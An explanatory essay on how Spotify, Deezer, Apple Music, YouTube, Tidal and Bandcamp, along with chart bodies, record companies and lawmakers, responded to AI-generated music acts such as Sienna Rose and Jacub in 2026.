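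The closest thing to a count comes from outside music. Digital Humanities Now's *Editors’ Choice* (2026) summarises an investigation that found more than 100 social media accounts, run from 34 countries, with sexualised AI-generated pictures of Black women. The investigators were looking for Black characters, so their total can't show whether operators choose Black characters more often than white ones.

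A useful study would take a random sample of AI acts, perhaps from the songs Deezer has flagged, record each act's genre and the apparent race of its persona, and compare the results with human acts in the same genres. Many human soul singers are Black, so a large number of Black AI soul singers could mean only that operators like making soul. If AI soul singers were more likely to be Black than human soul singers are, that would suggest that operators were choosing the faces for some reason other than genre.

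## How streaming services responded

When Sienna Rose's songs entered the Viral 50 in January 2026, Spotify treated them like any other songs. Deezer already tagged AI-generated songs and left them out of its recommendations. Bandcamp, a site where musicians sell music directly to fans, banned AI-generated music that month.

### The policies in January 2026

Spotify told the BBC that it neither promoted nor penalised tracks made with AI tools. The Irish Times (2026) reported that Spotify acted against AI music mainly when a song was a deepfake or infringed copyright.

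Spotify had defended this approach in August 2025, when it said in a statement carried by Michigan Public that it "doesn't dictate how artists present their work" and that artists were free to use a pseudonym. In September, in rules quoted by The Heights, it asked for "a nuanced approach to AI transparency" and objected to forcing every song into one category or another.

The comparison with pseudonyms doesn't fit Rose very well. Burial's early fans didn't know his name but rightly thought a producer was making the records, whereas anyone who thought the woman in Rose's pictures was singing was probably wrong. The objection to classifying every song is stronger, but a service can tag the clear cases and leave the rest untagged.

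Deezer began tagging AI-generated music in June 2025, after working on its detector for two and a half years. It wanted to be open with listeners and prevent fraud, because it had found that bots accounted for most plays of AI-generated songs.

Bandcamp bans music made wholly or substantially by AI (Boles, 2026, *Tidal bans fully AI-generated music from December 9*). The company said it wanted fans to be confident that humans had made the music they found there. This matters more to Bandcamp than to most services because many of its customers buy an album to support the person who made it.

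The word "substantially" makes Bandcamp's rule broad. A soul singer who recorded her own vocals over a backing track from Suno could break it, even though her song isn't fully AI-generated. Bandcamp also asked users to report music they suspect is AI-generated, which is a weak safeguard because listeners in experiments are bad at recognizing it.

### AI-generated music on Deezer

Deezer publishes the most complete figures on how much AI-generated music it receives. The share of daily uploads was about 10% in January 2025, 34% in November and 39% the following January. It passed 44% in April 2026, according to Boles. (Houghton dates the 44% to 2025, which doesn't fit Deezer's other figures.)

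Almost all of the growth in uploads that winter came from music generators, since other uploads stayed at roughly 95,000 tracks a day. By June 2026, Deezer was receiving nearly 90,000 AI-generated tracks a day, which would be close to half of the total if other uploads were still about the same.

Tidal's figures support Deezer's. Using a different detector, Tidal found that 43% of the tracks it received over 90 days in autumn 2026 were fully AI-generated. Distributors usually send the same songs to both services, so two accurate detectors should give similar results.

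People listen to very little AI-generated music. Boles reports that it accounts for 1% to 3% of plays on Deezer, and that up to 85% of those plays were fraudulent in 2025. If 85% are still fraudulent, genuine plays of AI-generated songs make up 0.15% to 0.45% of all plays, which is consistent with Apple Music's figure of less than 0.5%.

Music generators are useful for fraud because they supply large numbers of songs, which somebody previously had to record or steal. A million bot plays a day on one unknown song would be easy to notice. Spread over 10,000 songs, they come to 100 plays a day each, which looks like an ordinary amateur's audience.

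In June 2026, Deezer also began letting people search their playlists on other streaming services for AI-generated songs (Dent, 2026, *Deezer now helps users find AI music on other streaming platforms*). In October, it promised that users would be able to hide such songs from search results by the end of the year.

In a survey that Deezer published in November, 74% of streaming users didn't think they had fully AI-generated music in their playlists, but the company's internal data showed that 57% of people had some. If those figures describe similar groups, at least 31% of users have AI-generated songs in their playlists without realising it.

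### Spotify's credits and verification badge

Spotify's first step, announced in September 2025, was to let artists voluntarily disclose in a song's credits how they had used AI, for example for the vocals or instruments. Artists submit these credits through their distributor, and not every distributor offered them at first.

By August 2026, Spotify was receiving tens of thousands of AI credits a day. This shows that many musicians are willing to disclose their use of AI, but not how many fully AI-generated songs carry a credit, because the total can include credits from human bands that used AI for a single guitar part.

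In spring 2026, Spotify introduced Verified by Spotify, a badge for artists it had judged to be human. Profiles that mainly represent an AI-generated persona can't get it. The badge applies to artists rather than individual songs, although CBS News described it as showing whether a person or AI had created a song.

Spotify says its verified profiles cover more than 99% of the artists listeners actively search for. But Rose's listeners mostly seem to have come through recommendations, and those who never opened the profile would not have seen that it lacked a badge. Many small human acts also lack the badge, so its absence is poor evidence of AI.

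### Who gets an AI Persona badge

On 11 August 2026, Spotify announced an AI Persona badge for artists, due to appear from mid-September. Spotify defines an AI Persona as "an artist whose public identity represents an AI-generated photorealistic human".

An operator can turn on the badge in the account settings. Spotify also reviews artists' names and pictures itself, starting with profiles above a certain audience size. It hasn't published the threshold, but says it chose one that would cover the vast majority of profiles people visit. Rose's 438,000 monthly listeners in September probably put her above it.

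A profile gets the badge "AI Persona" if its operator disclosed the AI persona, or "Likely AI Persona" if Spotify identified it. Spotify notifies the operator, who can confirm the badge or appeal. If the operator does nothing, the badge stays. Spotify makes the final decision and may review a profile again if its name, picture or biography changes.

Spotify leaves acts with the AI Persona badge out of its automatic recommendations and the playlists its staff compile, unless a listener shows deliberate interest, such as by following the act. People can still search for the songs and play them, but an act like Rose would lose its main source of new listeners.

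The badges probably don't explain why her audience had fallen by September, because they only began to appear in the middle of that month.

Operators have little reason to disclose, because they lose recommendations as soon as they turn on the badge but otherwise lose them only if Spotify notices. The penalty is the same either way, apart from the word "Likely" on the badge. Spotify hopes operators will be as open as the musicians who submit AI credits, but it has announced no similar penalty for submitting those credits.

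### What the badge leaves out

Spotify's *AI Persona Badging*, a help page for listeners, explains that an artist with the badge may release entirely human-made music. The badge concerns only the pictured identity, so in Rose's case it would indicate whether the woman exists but not how the recordings were made.

A singer who performs every note herself could get the AI Persona badge and lose her recommendations if her profile shows an AI-generated portrait of an invented woman. An operator who uploads 45 songs made with Suno and uses a cartoon cat as the profile picture wouldn't qualify as an AI Persona.

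Rose's operator could try something similar by replacing the portraits with photographs of flowers. The act has changed its pictures before. Spotify might review the profile again, but it would no longer have portraits to assess. Its other rules against spam and low-effort content could still keep the songs out of recommendations.

Spotify says it focuses on identity because it can judge that more clearly than AI use. Musicians use AI in many ways, but a profile either represents a real person or doesn't. The company also said listeners disliked finding out that a seemingly human artist was AI-generated, which was a common complaint about Rose. The policy addresses that complaint fairly directly, but it does less for musicians who object to competing with AI-generated songs, however the artist is presented.

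### Whether Spotify removed 50 million or 75 million tracks

In October 2026, Spotify published figures on spam that many reports confused. According to McNeal (2026), in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions*, Spotify had left more than 50 million tracks out of its recommendations and had deleted more than 75 million from the service.

The 75 million figure dates from September 2025, when Spotify announced that it had removed "over 75 million spammy tracks" in the previous 12 months, as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *Spotify has deleted 75m+ 'spammy tracks'*. A Spotify director repeated the number in July 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *Spotify removes 75m AI 'slop' tracks from its platform* (2026). In October, Stereogum reported it as part of a new statement, and Houghton later wrote that the removal had happened in October.

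Spotify therefore made most of these deletions before Rose's first EP. At the same rate, its total would have reached about 150 million by autumn 2026. Either it has deleted far fewer tracks since, or it is still quoting last year's total.

Spotify recently excluded 50 million tracks from its recommendations. Schlinger (2026), in *Spotify verbannt im laufenden Jahr 50 Millionen KI-Tracks aus Empfehlungen*, dates this to 2026 and describes the tracks as probably AI-generated. McNeal dates it to the past year and calls the tracks AI slop and spam, which could include some human-made spam. Holt points out that Spotify hasn't necessarily deleted them. A song can stay on the service, and earn royalties if enough people find it, even if Spotify never recommends it.

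Deezer has detected more than 42 million AI-generated tracks in total, so 50 million is a large number even for Spotify. This suggests that Spotify's position had changed considerably since January, and that the change affected more than the profiles with a badge.

### Apple Music and YouTube

Apple Music relies mainly on record companies and distributors to disclose the use of AI. In early 2026, it began requiring them to add "Transparency Tags" to new releases. The tags cover artwork, tracks, compositions and music videos, according to Wieduwilt's *Apple Music’s new AI tagging rule affects 4 content categories*. Apple can remove a release that doesn't comply.

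These categories would suit Rose's case better than Spotify's badge because her operator could declare an AI-generated portrait, an AI-generated track, or both. But like any tags that suppliers provide, these work only if the operator is honest.

Apple can probably detect some AI-generated songs itself. It knew by August that they made up about a third of its uploads, which would be hard to work out from suppliers' declarations alone. In November, Boles reported that Apple was moving to a listener notice reading "Made With AI".

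YouTube Music introduced its own AI tags in the autumn of 2026. Houghton reported that by 7 December, YouTube had also cut royalties for AI music and added a detector for cloned voices. Lower royalties reduce the reward for uploading thousands of songs, but tags do so only if listeners turn the songs off. The detector could catch a clone of Jorja Smith, but not necessarily a voice like Rose's, which nobody has matched to a particular singer.

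### Tidal's change from tags to a ban

Tidal, owned by Jack Dorsey's company Block, changed its policy twice in six months. On 29 June 2026, it began tagging fully AI-generated recordings and stopped paying royalties on them. It said royalties should go to works "directly produced, written, and performed by people", according to Music Business Worldwide. Listeners could turn off all tagged songs in their settings.

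On 24 November, Tidal announced that it would delete fully AI-generated recordings from 9 December and reject new ones. Its head, Robert Andersen, said that musicians shouldn't find their work "buried under tracks no one asked for" (Houghton, 2026, *TIDAL Bans 100% AI Music, Deleting 29 Million Tracks*). Uploads of such recordings had continued in huge numbers after the royalties stopped, and made up more than 60% of deliveries on 6 November.

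Tidal is a small service, and an operator who uploads a song through a distributor can send it to Spotify and Apple Music at the same time, so losing the Tidal royalties has little effect on whether the song is worth uploading.

Tidal had tagged about 27 million tracks as AI-generated, or 6.3% of its catalogue, and attributed 94% of them to Suno. In the previous three months, 96% of the tagged tracks had not been played at all, and about a million had been played at least once.

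Tidal expects to delete 29 million tracks but has tagged only 27 million, and Boles notes that none of the reports explains the difference. New uploads could account for most of it. Tidal expects to reject 80,000 to 85,000 tracks a day once the ban begins. At that rate, the 15 days between the announcement and the ban would add about 1.2 million.

Tidal's ban covers only recordings that are wholly AI-generated. Songs by human performers who used AI for mixing or production can stay. Tidal takes no action over AI-generated compositions, so a person's recording of a melody written by a program would be allowed. Xania Monet's songs probably wouldn't be, because a program performs them, even though Telisha Jones writes the words.

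An operator might try to get around the rule by adding a human tambourine part to a song from Suno. The pre-ban version of Tidal's *AI Policy* acknowledges that a 99% AI-generated track might go untagged. Tidal accepted this to avoid false positives and said it would extend its rules as detectors improved.

False positives matter more when the penalty is deletion. Ircam Amplify, the commercial arm of a French research institute, makes Tidal's detector and reports a false-positive rate below 0.02%. If 27 million tracks are 6.3% of the catalogue, Tidal has about 400 million others. At a rate of 0.02%, it would wrongly delete up to 80,000 of them and reject perhaps another 20 human tracks a day.

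Tidal could avoid many of these mistakes by exempting everything it received before 2023, because commercial music generators of this kind didn't exist then. The earlier policy let artists appeal a wrong tag through a support form, but Boles found no published description of how to appeal a deletion.

### The policies compared

| Service | How it identifies AI music | What listeners see | Recommendations | Payment |
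|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotify | Reviews of artist profiles, voluntary credits | AI Persona badge, AI credits | Leaves out AI Personas unless the listener shows interest | Usual royalties |
| Deezer | Its own detector | Tag on albums with AI-generated tracks | Leaves out AI-generated tracks | Nothing for plays it judges fraudulent |
| Apple Music | Mainly suppliers' declarations | AI tags, with a "Made With AI" notice on the way | No general exclusion reported | No reduction reported |
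| YouTube | A detector for cloned voices, other methods unclear | AI tags | No general exclusion reported | Reduced royalties |
| Tidal, June to 8 December | Ircam Amplify's detector | AI tag and an off switch | Leaves them out if the listener turns them off | None |
| Tidal, from 9 December | The same detector, suppliers' metadata | No fully AI-generated songs, if detection works | Not applicable | Not applicable |
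| Bandcamp | User reports and its own review | No substantially AI-generated songs, if detection works | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Streaming services can label the same artist differently. A writer for Music Business Worldwide heard a song by an act called Sunlashed in a British clothes shop and looked it up. Deezer tagged it as AI-generated, while Spotify, Apple Music and Amazon Music showed no such notice.

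### The leaked report on Sienna Rose and Enlly Blue

On 7 December 2026, The Guardian published an investigation into how well these policies were working. It had obtained an internal report in which one of the three major record companies (Universal, Sony or Warner) compared how Spotify, Apple Music, YouTube, Deezer and Tidal tagged AI-generated music. The newspaper didn't name the company.

The investigation involved checking the same AI-generated releases on different services to see where they were tagged. The Guardian then sent examples of untagged songs and artist pages to the services for comment. It is unclear from accounts of the investigation how the record company chose the songs, how many it checked or how it established that they were AI-generated. A record company also has a commercial interest in showing that its competitors' songs need stricter treatment. But anyone with a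 subscription can check whether a song is tagged, and no service disputed the examples in the replies that Houghton reports.

Songs with millions of plays had no tag on some of the services. Releases by some artists, including Sienna Rose and the blues act Enlly Blue, could have a tag on one service but not on another. The record company rated Deezer the most consistent of the five, although it found untagged songs there too.

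Spotify replied that it doesn't promote AI-generated music in its algorithms or playlists. That claim is broader than its published policy, which excludes AI Personas and spam but not every AI-generated song. Spotify also said it gives a badge to AI-generated artists only if listeners might mistake them for humans. Yet some of the examples were AI acts that presented themselves as human musicians and had no badge when The Guardian published its article.

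That is a failure by Spotify's own standard. Spotify excludes acts from recommendations based on the badge, so an act it overlooks has no badge on its profile and may also stay in autoplay.

Apple Music said it was asking suppliers to review the songs and confirm the tags. But according to Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish summary of *The Guardian*'s coverage, Apple did not say whether it would tag them. Both accounts could be right, since Apple could ask suppliers for tags without promising that they would appear.

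YouTube quickly added tags to the songs it had been sent, but it hadn't found them itself. Tidal didn't reply.

Ed Newton-Rex, a former technology executive who campaigns for musicians' copyright, told The Guardian that the services were being "very permissive" and relied too much on uploaders to disclose their use of AI. His criticism applies best to Apple Music. Deezer instead relies on its own detector, which misses some songs.

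Deezer said that uploaders use special tools to remove the traces its software looks for, and that a future update would probably catch the songs in question. This appears to conflict with its January statement to TechRadar that it had detected and "clearly tagged" most of Rose's albums. Lee reported in December that Rose had no tag on Deezer.

The two statements could refer to different recordings. Rose's operator may have released new songs after January and altered them to escape detection, or deleted the tagged albums and uploaded altered copies. Deezer's explanation fits either possibility, though it was about the untagged songs in general, not Rose's specifically. It is harder to see why Deezer would remove a tag from a recording it had already identified.

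Another possibility is that the tags were never as complete as Deezer claimed. Stereogum found only one on 14 January. Deezer may have added the others over the following days, or some may never have appeared because of a display fault.

None of these explanations casts much doubt on what Deezer's detector found in January.

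## How charts, record companies and lawmakers responded

In January 2026, while Sienna Rose had three songs in the Viral 50, the most-played song on Spotify in Sweden was also credited to a singer who didn't exist. The organisation behind Sweden's official chart refused to list the song.

### Jacub and the Swedish chart

The song was "Jag vet, du är inte min" ("I know, you're not mine"), a sad folk-pop ballad credited to Jacub. It had 6.3 million plays and reached No. 1 on Spotify's Swedish Top 50, according to Music Business Worldwide's *AI-created track blocked from Sweden's Official Charts*. Jacub had about 936,000 monthly listeners, mostly in Sweden, which has fewer than 11 million people.

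*Song banned from Swedish charts for being AI creation* (2026), a BBC report reprinted by MyJoyOnline, explains that journalists found no tour dates, media appearances or significant social media profile for the singer. Reporters noticed the same gaps with Rose, but the Swedish investigation got further. The journalist Emanuel Karlsten looked up the song at STIM, the society that collects royalties for Swedish songwriters, and found five registered authors. Four were connected to Stellar, a Danish music publisher, two of them as co-founders. The fifth was Jacob Berg, which explains the singer's name.

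The same records linked Stellar's team to "Søsken", a song by another suspected AI act, Ingrid Eikeland. Karlsten concluded that Stellar was using "Søsken" to test the Norwegian market and Jacub to test the Swedish one.

Stellar's team had to register the song to collect songwriting royalties, and the registration exposed them. Rose's operator may have left no such record, because the main North American royalty societies don't register fully AI-generated songs. An operator can also avoid registration altogether by giving up songwriting royalties.

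Ludvig Werner, head of the Swedish branch of the trade body IFPI, which compiles the official chart, said that a "mainly AI-generated" song had no right to a place on it. Stellar replied that it was not "an anonymous tech company that has just 'pressed a button'". It said its writers and producers had worked many late nights and used AI only as a tool to assist them. Asked whether Jacub was real, the team answered, "That depends on how you define the term." Stellar also denied that its prompts had mentioned the Swedish singer Albin Lee Meldau.

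Most of this defence is irrelevant to the rule, because a song can take many late nights and still be mainly AI-generated. The claim that AI only assisted is relevant, but Stellar's published replies don't name a human singer. The ban had limited consequences because the song stayed on Spotify, where it could still earn royalties and appear in Spotify's own charts.

### "I Run" and Jorja Smith's voice

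Harrison Walker, the British dance act Haven's producer, sang the vocal on "I Run" (called "Run" in the BBC's report on Rose) and used Suno to turn it into a woman's voice. When the song spread on TikTok in October 2025, many people thought the singer was Jorja Smith. Townsend (2025), in *Jorja Smith's label condemns similarities in AI-assisted vocal on HAVEN.'s 'I Run'*, counted 1.95 billion views across 503,000 TikTok videos.

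Streaming services removed the song after receiving takedown notices that alleged impersonation. Billboard and the UK's Official Charts Company withheld it from their charts during the dispute, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Jorja Smith's label FAMM seeks share of royalties*. Haven then released a version sung by Kaitlin Aragon, which entered the UK Top 40 in late November and the Top 10 in early January. Broke, the company credited on several of Rose's songs, was one of the companies behind the release.

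Smith's record company, FAMM, objected to both versions. It alleged that Haven had used four distributors to get around takedowns and had relied on the public's confusion as marketing. It also said that Haven's representatives had asked whether Smith would sing on a remix, a request FAMM ignored.

FAMM wanted a share of the royalties. If it could show that AI had written the words and melody, it planned to divide any award among the songwriters who had worked with Smith. It also called for mandatory AI tags, and for companies to credit and pay the musicians whose work they use to train AI.

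FAMM's claim on the second version looks weak because Walker says he used AI only on the vocal, and Aragon replaced that vocal. Even if a program wrote the tune, FAMM would normally have to show that the program copied a substantial part of a particular song, not just Smith's style.

### Why nobody has made a similar claim over Rose

British law gives people no general right over their voice or likeness. But Complete Music Update's *Creators are collateral damage in AI race says Jorja Smith's label* points out that Smith's side could argue "passing off", which means misleading customers into thinking a product comes from someone else. A claimant has to prove an established reputation, a misrepresentation and resulting damage. Rihanna won such a case against the clothes chain Topshop in 2015 over a T-shirt with her photograph on it, because buyers were likely to think she had approved it.

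This argument was easier to make because many of Haven's posts carried the tag #jorjasmith. Without the tag, Walker could more plausibly say that he had asked for a soulful female voice and that the likeness was accidental.

Singers have more legal protection in some American states. In 1988, Bette Midler won an appeal against Ford, whose advertising agency had hired one of her former backing singers to imitate her in a commercial. The court held that deliberately imitating a famous singer's distinctive voice to sell a product could be unlawful in California.

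No singer is known to have made a claim of this kind over Rose. Listeners thought she sounded like Olivia Dean, but they didn't think Dean was secretly singing "Into the Blue". Rose has her own name and face, and the coverage mentions no posts that used a real singer's name to promote her. Dean would have had a better case if the operator had tagged the songs #oliviadean.

Someone who wants a song removed can write to Spotify, which prohibits impersonation, even if they don't know who uploaded it. Suing for money would be harder, because a lawsuit needs a defendant and Rose's operator is hidden. The people whose footage Rose's videos allegedly copied may have stronger claims than any singer, but those claims wouldn't affect the songs.

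### The record companies' rules for charts

On 29 July 2026, eleven music companies proposed rules for AI in official charts. They included the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, along with Believe, BMG, Concord and HYBE, the company behind the K-pop group BTS. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Majors, Believe, BMG, Concord, HYBE and more propose chart eligibility rules*, a chart should exclude a recording made with generative AI if there is "reason to believe" that it fails any of six conditions:

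1. The AI service is authorised and lawful.
2. The recording is "substantially human made".
3. It raises no concerns about manipulated plays or chart positions.
4. It complies with the law, including copyright and personality rights.
5. Its release doesn't break the AI service's own terms.
6. Streaming services tell listeners about the AI use, where laws or industry standards require it.

The companies didn't say how much human work is "substantial". The nearest thing to a definition is a voluntary tagging standard that eight music organisations, including IFPI and its American counterpart, the RIAA, had announced on 10 July. Under that standard, a track is AI-generated if AI produced all of it, the lead vocal, or a key instrumental part. It is AI-assisted if people made most of it and used AI for some elements.

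This is broader than the usual meaning of "AI-generated", because even a live soul band with an AI lead singer would count.

Rose's songs would very probably fail the second condition, and perhaps the first and sixth. But the rules would not have kept them out of the Viral 50, because the proposal applies to official charts and the Viral 50 was Spotify's own. The news coverage doesn't mention Rose entering any official chart.

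### How the chart companies answered

IFPI (2026) adopted the rules a day later. It applied them immediately to the charts it runs itself, which cover 28 countries in Latin America, the Middle East, Africa and Southeast Asia. It listed another 24 countries, including Sweden, France, Germany and South Korea, where it was working with its national groups to introduce the rules. The United States and the United Kingdom were on neither list.

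By 22 August, neither Billboard nor the Official Charts Company had said that it would adopt the rules, according to news.baeke.info (2026), a news digest. In January, Billboard held that its charts reflect what listeners like, so an AI song qualifies if it has enough sales, streams or airplay. Billboard uses Deezer's detector to identify AI-generated songs on its charts, but it hasn't treated this as a reason to exclude them. For example, it included Solomon Ray in its gospel ranking for 2026.

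British chart compilers have acted similarly. They listed Eddie Dalton on their sales chart in the spring and withheld "I Run" because of a dispute over a real singer's voice, not over AI in general.

Australia acted faster, banning AI-generated tracks from its official charts. PBS's *Australia's music industry bans AI-generated tracks from official charts* (2026) reported that an AI-assisted cover of Madonna's "Like a Prayer" by the DJ Josh Fawaz had spent 16 weeks in the top 20 for Australian singles. The song's credits were later changed to mention AI vocals and drums, according to Novara Media's *AI-Generated Songs Banned From Music Charts in Australia*.

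The trade body ARIA (2026) barred wholly AI-generated tracks from its charts, starting with the chart dated 31 August. It can remove a song retrospectively, withdraw its gold or platinum status and ask for a No. 1 award back. Artists can dispute a decision and submit evidence of how they made the recording.

ARIA's announcement requires only that a recording be substantially human-made and free of manipulation concerns. It doesn't mention the requirement to use an authorised AI service, so the Australian rule as announced would let a human band chart with a song it had touched up using an unlicensed AI program.

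### Sony's campaign and the deals with Suno and Udio

Sony Music has pressed for AI tags on every streaming service. In March 2026, its executive Dennis Kooker said that "transparency shouldn't be optional", according to a commentary by Tim Ingham, the founder of Music Business Worldwide. The July standard fell short of Sony's demand because it is voluntary and relies on artists, record companies and distributors to apply the tags.

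Ingham describes a stalemate in which streaming services want distributors to tag AI songs and distributors want the services to do it. A distributor that tagged strictly could lose customers to a rival. One distributor, DistroKid, delivered about 76% of the 1,551 most popular AI tracks in a study Ingham cites.

Ingham also thinks that people listen less when they know a song is AI-generated, and that this is why record companies want tags and services resist them. Those commercial motives are plausible, but they don't make the tags misleading, and most listeners in Deezer's survey wanted them.

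The record companies don't oppose AI music as such. All three major companies sued Suno and Udio in 2024 for copying recordings to train their programs. Warner settled with Suno in November 2025 and became its partner. Universal and Warner also licensed their music to Udio. As of July 2026, Sony had no deal with Udio, and Sony and Universal were still suing Suno. Sony therefore had less to gain from AI-generated songs than the other two when it campaigned for tags.

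These deals make the condition about "authorised" services hard to apply. In July, for example, one major had licensed Suno while two others were suing it. The condition also favours the record companies, since musicians who want to chart would have to use services that pay those companies. According to Complete Music Update's *Record labels come together to propose rules* (2026), only a small minority of AI tools are fully licensed.

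Musicians may object even when a record company has licensed the recordings they played on. The American Federation of Musicians, a union, is suing Universal and Warner over their deals with Suno and Udio, according to Jaybird (2026).

Since April, Believe, a distributor that signed the July proposal, has gone further than tagging by automatically blocking songs made with unlicensed generators. The company's founder calls its detector "99% reliable". If that means it wrongly blocks one in every 100 human-made songs, its error rate for those songs is at least 100 times the rate Deezer states for its own tool.

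### Which disclosure laws would reach Rose

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest rules. Article 50, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, requires suppliers of music generators to mark their output in a form that software can read. EU negotiators reached a deal in May that gave suppliers of generators already on the market until 2 December to comply. The article doesn't require streaming services to look for the mark or tell listeners about it.

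Article 50 also requires people who use AI professionally to disclose deepfakes, even if they live outside the EU, as long as the output is used there. But the Act defines a deepfake as realistic content that resembles "existing persons, objects, places, entities or events". That covers a clone of a real singer such as Jorja Smith, but it probably doesn't cover Rose's portraits and songs if she resembles nobody in particular.

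The disclosure duty could apply to the videos. If one of them reproduced Gracie Nielson's body and house, as she alleges, it resembled an existing person and place, and the operator would have to disclose any such video published since August. Most of Rose's known songs and videos came out before then, and it is uncertain how far the duty covers old material that is still online.

American rules come mainly from the states, and most of them protect real people. Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, covers imitations of an identifiable person's voice. The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill reintroduced in April 2025, would create a similar right nationwide. Neither would cover an AI-generated voice that listeners can't identify as a real person's.

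A New York law comes closer to covering Rose, but it applies only to advertisements. Since June 2026, it has required advertisers to disclose "synthetic performers", meaning AI-generated people who look human but aren't recognisable as anyone real. It exempts audio advertisements and some advertisements for creative works. It would not require a label on Rose's songs or her Spotify profile.

California's AI Transparency Act, scheduled to take effect in August 2026, resembles the first part of Article 50. The act requires large AI companies to put hidden marks in the images, video and audio their programs generate.

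The UK has no equivalent law on AI labelling. The government's 2024 consultation on copyright and AI sought views on labelling and imitation, and in March 2026 the government announced further work on both instead of a new law. Two months later the BPI, the British record industry's trade body, called on ministers to act on labelling.

### Separating AI-assisted from AI-generated songs

Any rule that treats the two kinds of song differently needs a way to separate them, and several of the disputed songs are borderline.

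| Recording | What people did | What AI did | Under the July standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rose, "Into the Blue" | Unknown | Apparently the vocals and instruments | AI-generated |
| Jacub, "Jag vet, du är inte min" | Wrote and produced it, according to Stellar | The voice, and perhaps much more | AI-generated |
| Josh Fawaz, "Like a Prayer" | Produced it | Vocals and drums | AI-generated if AI sang the lead |
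| Haven, "I Run", first version | Wrote, sang and produced it, according to Haven | Changed the singer's voice | Depends on whether a converted voice is "AI-produced" |
| Haven, "I Run", second version | Wrote, sang and produced it, according to Haven | No known part | Probably no tag |

The first version of "I Run" is the hardest to classify. Walker chose the timing and melody of every line, as any singer does, but listeners heard a voice that wasn't his. Producers have changed voices with software for decades, and nobody would call a song AI-generated because of a little pitch correction. A strict rule therefore needs a limit on how much software can change a voice.

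Hypebot's *The AI Chart Rules Ask if a Record Is Human* (2026) objects that the chart rules cover recordings but ignore AI-assisted songwriting, which leaves the meaning of "human-made" unclear. Someone could generate a soul ballad with Suno, hire a singer and a band to copy it note for note, and enter it in the charts as a human recording. The singer and the band would still be paid, and protecting musicians' income is part of the rules' purpose. A rule against AI songwriting would be nearly impossible to enforce, because detectors recognise only AI-generated audio.

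Enforcement is difficult even for recordings, because a chart company would need to know which programs a musician had used to check whether a service was authorised, and often only the musician could say. A producer might keep a chart position by hiding an AI vocal that could disqualify the song. ARIA's power to take back awards gives people some reason to be honest, but only if they expect to be caught.

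Billboard argues that a chart no longer shows what is popular if it leaves out a song that millions of people play. But charts have never been pure counts. Since 2017, for example, the UK singles chart has allowed each lead artist only three songs at a time, after Ed Sheeran filled most of the top 20. A chart company can reasonably exclude AI-generated songs too, as long as it publishes the rule and doesn't present the chart as a complete list of what people play.

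These objections are much stronger for "I Run" than for Rose. A chart company could allow every borderline song and still exclude recordings like Rose's, in which a program apparently produced both the vocals and the instrumental parts.
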